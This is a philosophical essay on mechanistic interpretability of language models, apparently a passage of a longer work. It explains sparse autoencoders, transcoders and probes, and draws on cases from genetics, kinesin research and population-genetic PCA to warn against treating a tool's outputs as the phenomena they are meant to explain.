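# When Interpretability Tools Define What They Are Meant to Explain

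## Phenomena, mechanistic explanations and tools for taking networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Researchers therefore build tools to divide the network's internal activity into smaller pieces, then label the pieces and use them to explain the behaviour. Common tools include sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes.

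Most such tools are themselves trained, with a size and settings that the researcher picks, so a tool's output depends on both the network and the tool. If researchers start explaining that output instead of the behaviour they set out to explain, without noticing the switch, the tool can hardly be shown to be wrong. Philosophers of science have long studied similar problems in physics and biology, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers should use that work.

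### Data and phenomena

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) argued that scientific theories explain phenomena rather than the data scientists observe. Data, such as particle detector photographs, reaction times and thermometer readings, serve as evidence for phenomena, which are stable facts. One of their examples of a phenomenon is the recency effect in memory, people's tendency to recall the last items of a list best.

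Their main illustration is the melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius. An experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, attaches a thermometer to the outside, and records the temperature when the tube changes colour. Repeated readings differ slightly because they depend on the melting point and also on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer, its distance from the metal and the experimenter's attention. If these disturbances are independent, additive, roughly equal in size and as likely to raise a reading as lower it, the readings will be roughly normally distributed. Their mean will then be a good estimate of the true value, though it need not match any single reading. A theory of the structure of lead can explain its melting point, but no theory could explain why the fourth reading was a little high, because too many passing causes affected it.

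The distinction between data and phenomena has had critics, and Woodward (2011) was still answering them two decades later in *Data and phenomena*. But it carries over to language models fairly easily. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a capable model will usually continue with "Mary". Researchers call this capacity indirect object identification. Each continuation is a piece of data, and the capacity is the phenomenon. Researchers can establish the phenomenon without examining the network's internals, by swapping the names and sentence frames and counting correct continuations. They therefore have independent access to it, meaning that they can detect it without using the tool under test.

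*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a line of research in which researchers define a capability by a set of prompts that exercise it. They then propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components with the connections between them, and count it as successful if it recovers the network's performance on those prompts.

### Explaining by mechanism

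For much of the twentieth century philosophers held that to explain a phenomenon is to derive it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, objected that biologists seldom work that way. When cells break down food, they can make only so much ATP (the molecule that stores the released energy) for the oxygen they use. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the maximum ratio as three to one. Calling this ratio a law would leave out the reason for it, which is that the main process for making ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water.

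Philosophers who think of explanation this way are called new mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most of them now define a mechanism for a phenomenon as, roughly, parts whose activities and interactions are organized in a way that produces the phenomenon. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example, the phenomenon is the heart's pumping of blood. The parts include four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from flowing back. The heart pumps blood only if these parts are in the right places and act at the right times.

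The phenomenon comes first in this scheme and determines which parts belong to the mechanism. An explanation of heart sounds, for example, would have to include the chest wall, through which the sounds travel, but the chest wall plays no part in an explanation of how the heart pumps blood.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen caution that people explain things with a model of a mechanism, such as a diagram, a text or a set of equations, and that the mechanism in nature explains nothing by itself. A model can describe parts that the system does not have.

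Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the scheme to neural networks, treating neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation as candidate parts. Williams and colleagues do the same but doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This standard is looser, but the predictions and interventions still concern the network and can fail.

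### Decomposition and localization

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson gave an influential account of how to find the parts of a mechanism in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Their account has two components, decomposition and localization.

In decomposition, the investigator divides the explanatory task by assuming that an activity of the whole system results from a few subordinate functions that interact only a little. Localization assigns each function to a particular component, as when a biologist makes the cell nucleus responsible for genetic control. The component can be spread across the system, but localization commits the investigator to the claim that something in the system really performs the function. Localization may still explain very little. Ylikoski notes in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that the simplest localizations, such as the phrenologists' map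 of faculties on the brain, at best tell us what produces an effect and leave open how.

Bechtel and Richardson call both strategies heuristics, shortcuts that people need because they cannot search every possible explanation. A heuristic assumes something about the problem and fails systematically where that assumption is false. Their example is BACON, an early computer program that looked for numerical laws. It recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own data, but it could return only laws of the mathematical forms that its designers had built in. They warn that a whole line of research can go wrong in the same way, with results that are "simply artifacts of the simplifying assumptions" behind it.

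One of their cases is the chemist Justus Liebig, who in 1842 worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the chemical composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted all the data he had used, but Claude Bernard then showed by physiological experiment that animals also build up substances they need. Another of their examples, about a radio, shows a mistake typical of localization. When an experimenter removes a resistor, the radio reliably hums, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the resistor's function is to suppress the hum.

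An investigator may also have the right general picture with the wrong parts in it, or the system may not divide into nearly independent parts at all. Nobody can tell in advance. Bechtel and Richardson say that one finds out afterwards, by seeing how closely the decomposed model approximates the behaviour of the system. It follows that the investigator needs some description of that behaviour which does not come from the decomposition. (Repeated failure sometimes leads researchers to revise the description itself, a move with a respectable history in biology.)

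### Activations and superposition

The language models in question are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position by a list of numbers. Every layer then adds to that list. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the list at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

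The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The running total $h_\ell$ is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position, either in the residual stream or at the output of one of these modules. Its length $d$ is often in the thousands.

The obvious parts to study are single neurons, each of which contributes one number to such a vector. Unfortunately many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property or variable that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. Suppose that each feature $i$ has its own direction $\phi_i$ in the space of activations,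 and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, provided they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The features then share neurons, which would account for the mixed responses.

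Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can give mixed responses even when features do not outnumber neurons, so such responses do not establish superposition. They add that tools built on the hypothesis can produce readable results where there is no superposition. Readable results are therefore weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem.

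### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of a larger one. The idea is that if activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, training might recover the list. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z .$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder turns $z$ into $\hat h$, an estimate of the original activation (some versions also add a constant vector). Each entry of $z$ is the activation value of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that latent's direction. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training. Barez and colleagues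 give four to eight times $d$ as standard for middle layers.

Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers want to keep L0 low, which is the average number of latents active at once. But small adjustments don't change a count, so training has no slope to follow, and the penalty uses the sum of sizes instead. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Newer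 designs skip the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

In a toy example, an activation has two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and an SAE has three latents. Each latent's value is the dot product of its direction with $h$, minus 0.5 (the encoder's bias), or zero if the result is negative.

| Latent | Direction | Before zeroing | Value | Contribution |
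|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.4, −0.3) |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Latents A and B are active, and C is inactive. The contributions add up to $\hat h = (1.3, 0.9)$, which leaves an error of $(0.7, 0.1)$. The squared error is $0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5$, a tenth of the squared length of $h$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$, and the loss is 2.5.

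These directions allow a perfect reconstruction, since values of 2 for A and 1 for B give exactly $(2, 1)$. But the penalty would then be 3, and so would the loss, which is higher than the loss of the flawed reconstruction. Some of the error in this kind of SAE therefore comes from the objective itself, however well the training goes. Researchers often include the reconstruction error as an explicit term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language-model circuits, writes the residual stream as $x = \text{decode}(a) + e$, where $a$ holds the latent values and $e$ is the error. The equation holds for any SAE, however bad, because $e$ is defined as the difference between $x$ and $\text{decode}(a)$.

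The loss does not assign meanings to latents. Researchers, or language models they use, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, look for what the passages have in common, and write a label.

An SAE is much like BACON in this respect. Training returns a list of directions that combine by addition, a few at a time, whether or not the network computes that way. Researchers can measure how well the list reconstructs the activations, but the form of the answer is fixed before training begins.

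### Transcoders and probes

A transcoder is built much like an SAE but has a different target. It takes the vector that enters an MLP, $h^{\text{in}}$, and estimates the vector that the MLP produces from it, $h^{\text{out}}$. It computes $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})$ and $\hat h^{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$, and its loss, like an SAE's, combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. An SAE describes an activation that the network has already computed, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so the transcoder's latents are candidates for intermediate stages of that step. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

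A probe is a classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property of the network's input, for instance whether the current word is a noun. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ and converts the result into a probability. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on examples they have already labelled, so the concept comes from the researcher, whereas an SAE or a transcoder gets its labels after training. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activation in a form that a simple classifier can extract. To find out whether the network also uses that information, researchers have to intervene on the activation and watch the output.

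### Latents and features

Latents are parts of the tool, as distinct from the features of the network it is used to study. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as one encoder-decoder pair in the SAE's dictionary, a learned feature "of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of which latents are active together, reserves "feature" for a concept the model operates on and describes a latent as a learned direction that "may encode" one.

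Many researchers do not distinguish these terms. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, uses "feature" for the value that a single SAE unit computes, but the word has several competing definitions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that people commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. This interpretation is a hypothesis about the network, but it can go unnoticed when it is treated as terminology.

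In Bogen and Woodward's terms, a latent's value on a given text is data. Like the thermometer reading, it has several causes: the network, the dictionary size, the penalty and the random numbers with which training began. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when researchers repeat the training with another random seed. Similarly, in the toy example, a different dictionary might contain a latent that points along $(2, 1)$. That latent alone, with a value of about 1.74, would rebuild the activation with a squared error of 0.25 and a total loss of about 1.99, compared with 2.5 for A and B together. The loss on this activation is therefore lower with one part than with two, but it contains no term for how many parts the network uses.

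The formal version of this worry concerns identifiability. Suppose a true dictionary $D^*$ exists and each activation is $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, with sparse strengths $z^*$ and a little noise $\epsilon$. An SAE is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the entries. Classical results guarantee recovery when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think large language models probably do not meet this condition, and advise researchers to present SAE latents as one workable approximate decomposition. To support the claim that a particular latent corresponds to something the network uses, they recommend checking whether suppressing it removes the matching concept, and only that concept, from the output, and whether activating it adds only that concept.

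When researchers explain a network's behaviour in terms of latents, the behaviour is the phenomenon and the latents are proposed parts of a mechanism. When they then explain the latents themselves (why they arise, what they mean, how they affect one another), the latents become the phenomenon. This raises the question of what evidence, independent of the tool, shows that a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, and what result would show that it does not.

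## How sciences revise what they set out to explain

Scientists often end up explaining something other than what they set out to explain, and this is not always a mistake. They may start with a rough description of a phenomenon, learn more about the system, and find that the description was wrong or badly suited to their purposes. Bechtel and Richardson call this change reconstituting the phenomenon. They regard it as a normal part of research on mechanisms, because researchers' models also shape their ideas about what needs explaining. An interpretability researcher who moves from a network's behaviour to an SAE's latents could appeal to this tradition. Whether the appeal succeeds depends on what made biologists' revisions good.

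### From visible traits to enzymes

Bechtel and Richardson's example comes from genetics. Early geneticists wanted to explain how visible traits, such as the colour of a flower or of a fly's eyes, pass from one generation to the next. They crossed organisms, counted the offspring with each trait, and attributed the differences to genes. This worked best where one gene made one visible difference, but most traits depend on many genes. By the mid-1930s geneticists knew of some 26 genes for eye colour in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, but no single gene determined eye colour, and listing them did not explain what each one did.

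In his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle (1958) describes how he and Boris Ephrussi transplanted the embryonic eyes of one fly larva into the body of another. Two mutants, vermilion and cinnabar, lack the brown pigment of normal eyes, but the eyes of both developed a normal colour in a normal host. The host was evidently supplying something the mutants could not make. A vermilion eye also turned normal in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar eye stayed cinnabar in a vermilion host. Both eyes should have stayed mutant if the mutants lacked the same substance, and both should have turned normal if they lacked two unrelated substances.

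Beadle and Ephrussi explained the asymmetry by a chain of reactions:

$$\text{precursor} \xrightarrow{\ \text{vermilion gene}\ } \text{substance 1} \xrightarrow{\ \text{cinnabar gene}\ } \text{substance 2} \longrightarrow \text{brown pigment}$$

Vermilion flies cannot make substance 1, and cinnabar flies cannot turn it into substance 2. A vermilion eye in a cinnabar host therefore receives substance 1 and carries out the remaining reactions itself, but a cinnabar eye in a vermilion host receives neither substance. This linked each gene to one reaction, and presumably to one enzyme, the protein that makes the reaction run. The physician Archibald Garrod had reached much the same view of an inherited disease by 1908, but few geneticists took notice.

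Several laboratories then spent years identifying the two substances. Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum decided instead to start with reactions whose chemistry was already known and look for mutations that stopped them. *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* (Beadle and Tatum, 1941) gave two reasons for no longer starting from visible traits. Geneticists could study only mutations that did not kill the organism, and these tended to involve inessential reactions. Visible traits, especially those of shape, were also likely to depend on systems of reactions too complex to analyse.

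Beadle and Tatum chose the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, which can live on salts, sugar and the vitamin biotin because it makes its other vitamins and its amino acids itself. They irradiated spores, crossed them with a strain of the opposite mating type, and grew single spores from the cross on a medium rich in vitamins and amino acids. A mutant that could no longer make one of these substances would survive there. They then transferred part of each culture to a minimal medium of salts, sugar and biotin. A culture that failed to grow on it could no longer make something the rich medium contained, and they identified the missing substance by trying partly supplemented media in turn.

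They prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any, because they feared that a long run of negative results would discourage them. The 299th needed vitamin B6 and the 1,085th needed vitamin B1. Soon they had dozens of mutants. They crossed the mutants with the original strain to check that a single gene was responsible. Each *Neurospora* spore sac holds eight spores, and a change in one gene should give four mutant and four normal spores in every sac. They found this pattern.

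Geneticists now used a single gene to explain the production of an enzyme rather than a visible trait. The change was convenient for Beadle and Tatum, but Beadle says that the "one gene–one enzyme" hypothesis led to the method, not the reverse, and that they never doubted they would find the mutants. The method could also miss genes with several essential functions. A mutation in such a gene might produce a spore that no single supplement could rescue, and Beadle and Tatum would never have added that spore to their collection. Dubova and Goldstone describe the general difficulty in *Carving joints into nature*: scientists are supposed to revise their concepts in the light of evidence, but those concepts have already influenced what they measure and how accurately.

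The results could still have gone against the hypothesis. The crosses could have produced other ratios, or most of the mutants could have needed several unrelated supplements. Mutations that arose independently and abolished the same enzyme could have been scattered over the chromosomes, but Beadle cites a number of cases in which such mutations lay in one small segment. The hypothesis did turn out to be partly wrong. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *The Function of Genes* notes that biologists now know many exceptions to it.

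No one had to give up the original phenomenon either, the inheritance of traits such as eye colour in flies. *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics* (2004) connects enzymes back to traits by describing how a large enough loss of activity in any one enzyme may change a characteristic of the whole system, such as its ability to grow. Strauss (2016), in *Biochemical Genetics and Molecular Biology*, thinks that people misjudge the importance of the *Neurospora* work when they treat it mainly as support for one gene–one enzyme, because much of its value lay in the general method. If that is right, the new target of explanation was worth having even where the hypothesis failed.

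### Towards parts and towards abstraction

Kronfeldner's *Reconstituting Phenomena* classes the move to enzymes as a revision towards parts. The enzyme is a component of the visible trait and a more immediate effect of the gene. Psychiatric geneticists do something similar when, instead of looking for genes for schizophrenia, they look for genes that affect narrower characteristics associated with it, such as the control of eye movements.

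Biologists can also revise a phenomenon towards abstraction, by explaining differences in a trait instead of the trait. Kronfeldner's example is human height, which depends on many genes and on nutrition. With some invented averages, in centimetres:

| | Poor nutrition | Good nutrition | Effect of nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 152 | 162 | 10 |
| Men | 164 | 174 | 10 |
| Difference | 12 | 12 | 0 |

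Nutrition makes everyone taller in this table but does not change the 12-centimetre gap between men and women. A geneticist explaining the gap can therefore leave out nutrition, and a historian explaining why both groups grew by 10 centimetres can leave out the genetic difference between the sexes. Each now has one cause for one effect, although both causes contribute to any person's height.

Whether the geneticist may ignore nutrition is a question of fact. If good nutrition raised the men's average to 178 centimetres, the gap would be 12 centimetres in one column and 16 in the other, so nutrition would affect the gap. Kronfeldner grants that the parallel case is an idealization.

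She compares such revisions to the trick of an archer in a Jewish parable, who shoots at a fence and then paints a target around the arrow. Scientists have a favourite kind of cause, often the one their discipline has methods for, and they adapt the phenomenon until that cause explains it. She defends this strategy, but objects when people switch from explaining a trait to explaining differences in it without saying so, as she thinks Francis Fukuyama did in a discussion of height. In her view, the strategy yields partial knowledge that researchers can later combine, because the various differences all concern the same trait.

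Her defence relies on researchers being able to measure the trait independently of any explanation for it. Anyone can measure height without knowing which genes or diets affect it, so the geneticist and the historian can always check their results against the same people. For a latent, the equivalent would be a link to some behaviour that the network shows whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on it.

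### Reasons for changing the description

Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, disagrees with several philosophers of mechanism who hold that researchers should split a phenomenon in two when they find two mechanisms where they expected one. In his account, researchers characterize a phenomenon by listing its features and the conditions that produce or prevent it. They want this description so that they can predict the phenomenon, build theories that cover it, and produce or block it at will. All these aims require an accurate description, and researchers can test its accuracy directly. They have reason to doubt it if the stated conditions produce different features, or if the features appear under conditions that it excludes.

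His main case is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells. Terje Lømo reported it in 1966, after applying rapid high-voltage stimulation to cells in the hippocampus of anaesthetized rabbits. The receiving cells responded more strongly for minutes afterwards. Tim Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin later produced the effect in rabbits without anaesthetic, so the description of the conditions for it changed. None of them was trying to explain the effect at that stage.

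In the 1980s researchers traced potentiation in the hippocampus to a particular molecule, the NMDA receptor. They also found apparently similar effects elsewhere in the brain, some of which did not involve that receptor. Colaço points out that they did not split the phenomenon on that basis alone. They went back and compared the effects and found that they differed in strength and needed different triggers. Stimulation that produced one could even prevent another. Many researchers then concluded that there were several phenomena. Researchers have a parallel dispute about whether an early and a late phase of potentiation are distinct. Molecular differences have not settled it, because researchers still disagree about the phases' triggers and durations.

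So discovering a second mechanism is a reason to suspend judgement and look again, but a new description should be based on the phenomenon's own features and conditions. Colaço allows an exception where details of a mechanism directly contradict the description, but thinks this is rare. His earlier paper, *Rip it up and start again* (Colaço 2018), examines a description that researchers abandoned altogether, that of memory transfer, in which an untrained animal supposedly acquired a memory from the brain material of a trained one. Colaço ties its rejection to problems of replication and confounding that its investigators failed to resolve.

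The advice applies readily to interpretability. When an SAE has two latents for what looked like one capacity, researchers have reason to check whether the network's behaviour also shows two distinct capacities, but the latents alone don't establish that it does.

### How kinesin walks

Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo through cells along microtubules, is a harder case. Microtubules are hollow tubes made of parallel strands. Kinesin has two heads that bind to this track, and it advances in steps of 8 nanometres. Bollhagen, a philosopher of science, argues that researchers revised their description of kinesin's walking to get more out of their main experimental tool, and that the revision had nothing to do with explaining how kinesin walks. At first glance, this is what a critic of interpretability would complain about.

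Howard, Hudspeth and Vale introduced the tool, the single-molecule motility assay, in 1989. They stuck kinesin molecules to glass with their heads pointing up and watched microtubules glide over them. At first the microtubules moved only when there was a lot of kinesin on the glass. Either kinesin worked only in teams, in which case the assay could not work with single molecules, or contact with the glass was damaging most of the molecules. They treated the glass to prevent damage and got movement with a third of the kinesin. Each moving microtubule also swivelled about one fixed point and drifted off once its trailing end reached that point, as it would if a single molecule were holding it.

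They suggested that kinesin walks "hand over hand". At the time this meant only that at least one head is always attached to the track and that the heads coordinate their activity. A decade of further assays supported both claims. For instance, in microtubules with 12 or 14 strands, the strands wind around the tube. When these microtubules glided, they rotated in the direction and at the pitch expected if kinesin follows a single strand. Fluorescently labelled kinesin with two heads travelled 600 nanometres on average before detaching, while one-headed versions showed no detectable movement.

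Several quite different gaits fitted this description. In one, the inchworm, the same head always leads and the other catches up behind it. An inchworm never lets go of the track and has coordinated heads, so it counted as hand-over-hand too. Researchers could not tell these gaits apart with the assay as they then used it, so they had to argue from other evidence, such as whether the track had binding sites close enough together for an inchworm's heads.

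In 1996 Howard pointed out that if kinesin's two heads were equivalent and took turns in the lead, as one model held, the molecule should turn half a circle at every step, always in the same direction, and wind up its cargo like the rubber band in a toy aeroplane. Howard supposed that kinesin's flexible neck absorbed the twist. In 2002 Hua and colleagues tested for the rotation with a kinesin derivative whose stiff neck would have to pass the twist on to the microtubule. They saw no such rotation.

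The classification of gaits changed with this experiment. Researchers now divided hand-over-hand walking into a symmetric kind, which produces the twist, and an asymmetric kind, in which alternate steps differ in such a way that the turns cancel. They also separated the inchworm from both. Hua and colleagues thought so exact a cancellation implausible and came out for the inchworm. In the next two years other groups tested that conclusion with assays that could distinguish the remaining gaits:

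| Gait | Rotation with a stiff neck | Rhythm when both heads are identical | Movement of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric hand-over-hand | half a turn per step | even | 16 nm, then a pause |
| Asymmetric hand-over-hand | none | can limp | 16 nm, then a pause |
| Inchworm | none | even | 8 nm every step |
| Observed | none | limp in some molecules | 16 nm, then a pause |

A head that overtakes its partner must travel 16 nanometres to move the middle of the molecule by 8, whereas in the inchworm model each head moves only 8. The limp meant that successive steps differed. Researchers again said that kinesin walks hand over hand, but now they meant the asymmetric version. Bollhagen stresses that instruments that could detect a limp had been in use for more than ten years, but researchers had lacked a classification that gave them a reason to look for one.

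This may not be a change of phenomenon at all. In both 1989 and 2004, biophysicists wanted to know how kinesin steps, and the change could naturally be described as finding a better way to test rival answers. Bollhagen replies, in effect, that a phenomenon is an object of research only under some description, with criteria that experiments can apply, and that these criteria changed. Either way, the continuity of the question matters for judging the episode.

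Rotation was a useful criterion because the assay could detect it, but the assay did not determine whether rotation would occur. The prediction failed, which counted against a version of the view that most users of the assay held. Hua and colleagues' preferred answer then failed too, on measurements of rhythm and head movement that did not depend on the rotation experiment. Both answers could fail because the criteria described what the molecule does, not just what the assay shows. An operational definition, which identifies a phenomenon with the result of a measuring procedure, would have made these failures impossible.

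The question is still open. Scheiderer, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-color MINFLUX*, used a high-precision form of fluorescence microscopy and concluded that kinesin takes "Chassé-Inchworm" steps, contrary to the hand-over-hand consensus. If they are right, the revision of 2002–2004 reached the wrong conclusion. It would still have been an honest revision, because it made a claim about kinesin that a different instrument could contradict.

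### Migrations in maps of human genes

Population geneticists had a worse experience with principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarizing large tables of numbers. In the late 1970s Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began applying it to the frequencies of gene variants in populations across whole continents. The first principal component is the pattern across populations that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component gives every population a score, which can be plotted on a map.

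The maps showed gradients and waves, which Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted as traces of ancient expansions, such as the spread of farmers across Europe. This interpretation lasted nearly thirty years, until *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that PCA produces such patterns even without an expansion.

Four villages in a row are enough to see why. Suppose that people only ever move between neighbouring villages, at the same rate in both directions, so that villages are genetically more alike the closer they are. Let the covariance of their gene frequencies, a measure of how far they vary together, be 4 for a village with itself, 3 for neighbours, 2 at two steps and 1 at three:

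$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA subtracts the average over the villages for each gene variant and then computes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which are the components. Up to scale they are:

| Component | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 68% |
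| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.41 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 | 12% |

Component 1 is a gradient from one end of the row to the other. Component 2 contrasts the two ends with the middle, and component 3 changes direction one more time than component 2. They are cosine waves of a half, one, and one and a half cycles, sampled at four points. Nothing in $K$ represents a journey. Since neighbours are alike, the pattern that captures the most variation has to change gradually along the row, so it can vary widely only by running from one extreme to the other. The next component has to be uncorrelated with that gradient and change as gradually as possible, so it bends once. The direction of the gradient is also meaningless, because multiplying a component by −1 gives an equally good one.

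In the supplement to their paper, Novembre and Stephens show that the principal components are approximately sine waves when covariance depends only on distance and the populations are evenly spaced on a line. On a square grid, the components are two-dimensional waves, typically two gradients at right angles followed by a saddle and a mound. These are close to the patterns that the JPEG format combines to form images. Climate scientists, who also use principal component analysis, had been debating how to interpret such maps since at least the 1980s.

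Novembre and Stephens also simulated populations on a 31 by 31 grid with constant, uniform migration. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient and the second a gradient perpendicular to it. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or bowl. The angle of the first gradient varied from run to run, but about ten of the 45 pairs of runs agreed in both gradients. Two continents with unrelated histories could therefore produce maps that appear to show the same history.

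They also tried real data from greenish warblers, birds whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The populations do not interbreed where the ends of the ring meet, so for PCA the ring is equivalent to a line. The first component followed a bird's position along that line, and the second followed its distance from the middle, as in the row of villages.

None of this showed that farmers had not spread across Europe. It showed that the maps were poor evidence that they had. The weight of a pattern as evidence depends on the ratio

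$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{expansion})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{local movement only})} ,$$

and for a bare gradient or wave both probabilities are high, so the ratio is near one. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues could have found this out earlier by running PCA on populations with no expansion in their past (controls with random networks do the same job for SAEs). The kinesin experiments differ on precisely this point. A rotating microtubule would have favoured one gait over the others, and its absence eliminated that gait.

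Later work made the old reading even harder to defend. The 2012 review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes how François and colleagues simulated farmers expanding across Europe and interbreeding to varying degrees with the hunter-gatherers already there. The resulting gradients often ran at right angles to the expansion. The reason is allele surfing, in which gene variants that happen to be at the front of an expansion spread with it and become common in the newly settled territory. So even where an expansion happened, the most prominent gradient may not show its direction correctly.

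Other geneticists asked what the components do measure. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) derived them from the average time back to the common ancestor of each pair of genomes. Migration, isolation and mixing between populations all affect these averages, so PCA results depend on history, but different histories that produce the same averages also produce the same components. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) instead changed the method, combining PCA with a statistical model of how similarity declines with distance and correcting the maps for that decline. Any pattern that remains after the correction is better evidence of a particular migration.

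## How a tool's output takes the place of the phenomenon

The gradients on Cavalli-Sforza's maps may have been weak evidence of migrations, but other geneticists could question that evidence because they still distinguished a gradient from a migration. An interpretability researcher who no longer distinguishes a latent from a feature of the network can hardly ask whether the two correspond.

### What counts as substitution

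Substitution means treating a tool's output as the phenomenon itself, without independent grounds. It has four parts:

1. Researchers set out to explain a behaviour or capacity of a system.
2. They apply a tool to the system and obtain an output.
3. They go on to measure or explain the output under the name of the original behaviour or capacity.
4. Their only grounds for equating the two come from the tool.

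Studying latents for their own sake is fine, as long as researchers say that they are doing so. For example, someone who asks why two SAEs with different random seeds disagree is studying SAEs. Substituting a tool's output for the phenomenon is an error in reasoning, even if the conclusion is true. The latent may correspond to something the network uses, but researchers cannot know that from the tool's output alone.

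Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a common way that a tool's output takes the place of the phenomenon. Researchers begin with a favoured kind of object, such as neurons or circuits, get promising results with it, and then tend to assume that the phenomenon is organized at that level too. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of object as a hypothesis and describing the phenomenon precisely enough to know what kind of organization an explanation has to capture.

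### From Arabic to a latent

Suppose researchers want to know how a language model recognises Arabic. They are asking about a capacity, which anyone can check without looking inside the model. The model continues Arabic text in Arabic, and a larger model can also name the language or translate it. The researchers train an SAE on the activations of one layer, search for latents that are active on Arabic passages, and label one they find "Arabic". When a colleague asks how the model recognises Arabic, they reply that it uses its Arabic feature. Their next project examines which passages activate the latent most, which other latents point in similar directions, and whether the same latent appears in a larger dictionary. The researchers still talk about how the model recognises Arabic, but they are no longer studying that capacity.

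The search and the label are harmless, since a label is only a guess about when the latent is active. The reply to the colleague goes further and attributes the recognition of Arabic to a part of the network. So far, the only evidence for this localization is that the latent tends to be active on the Arabic passages.

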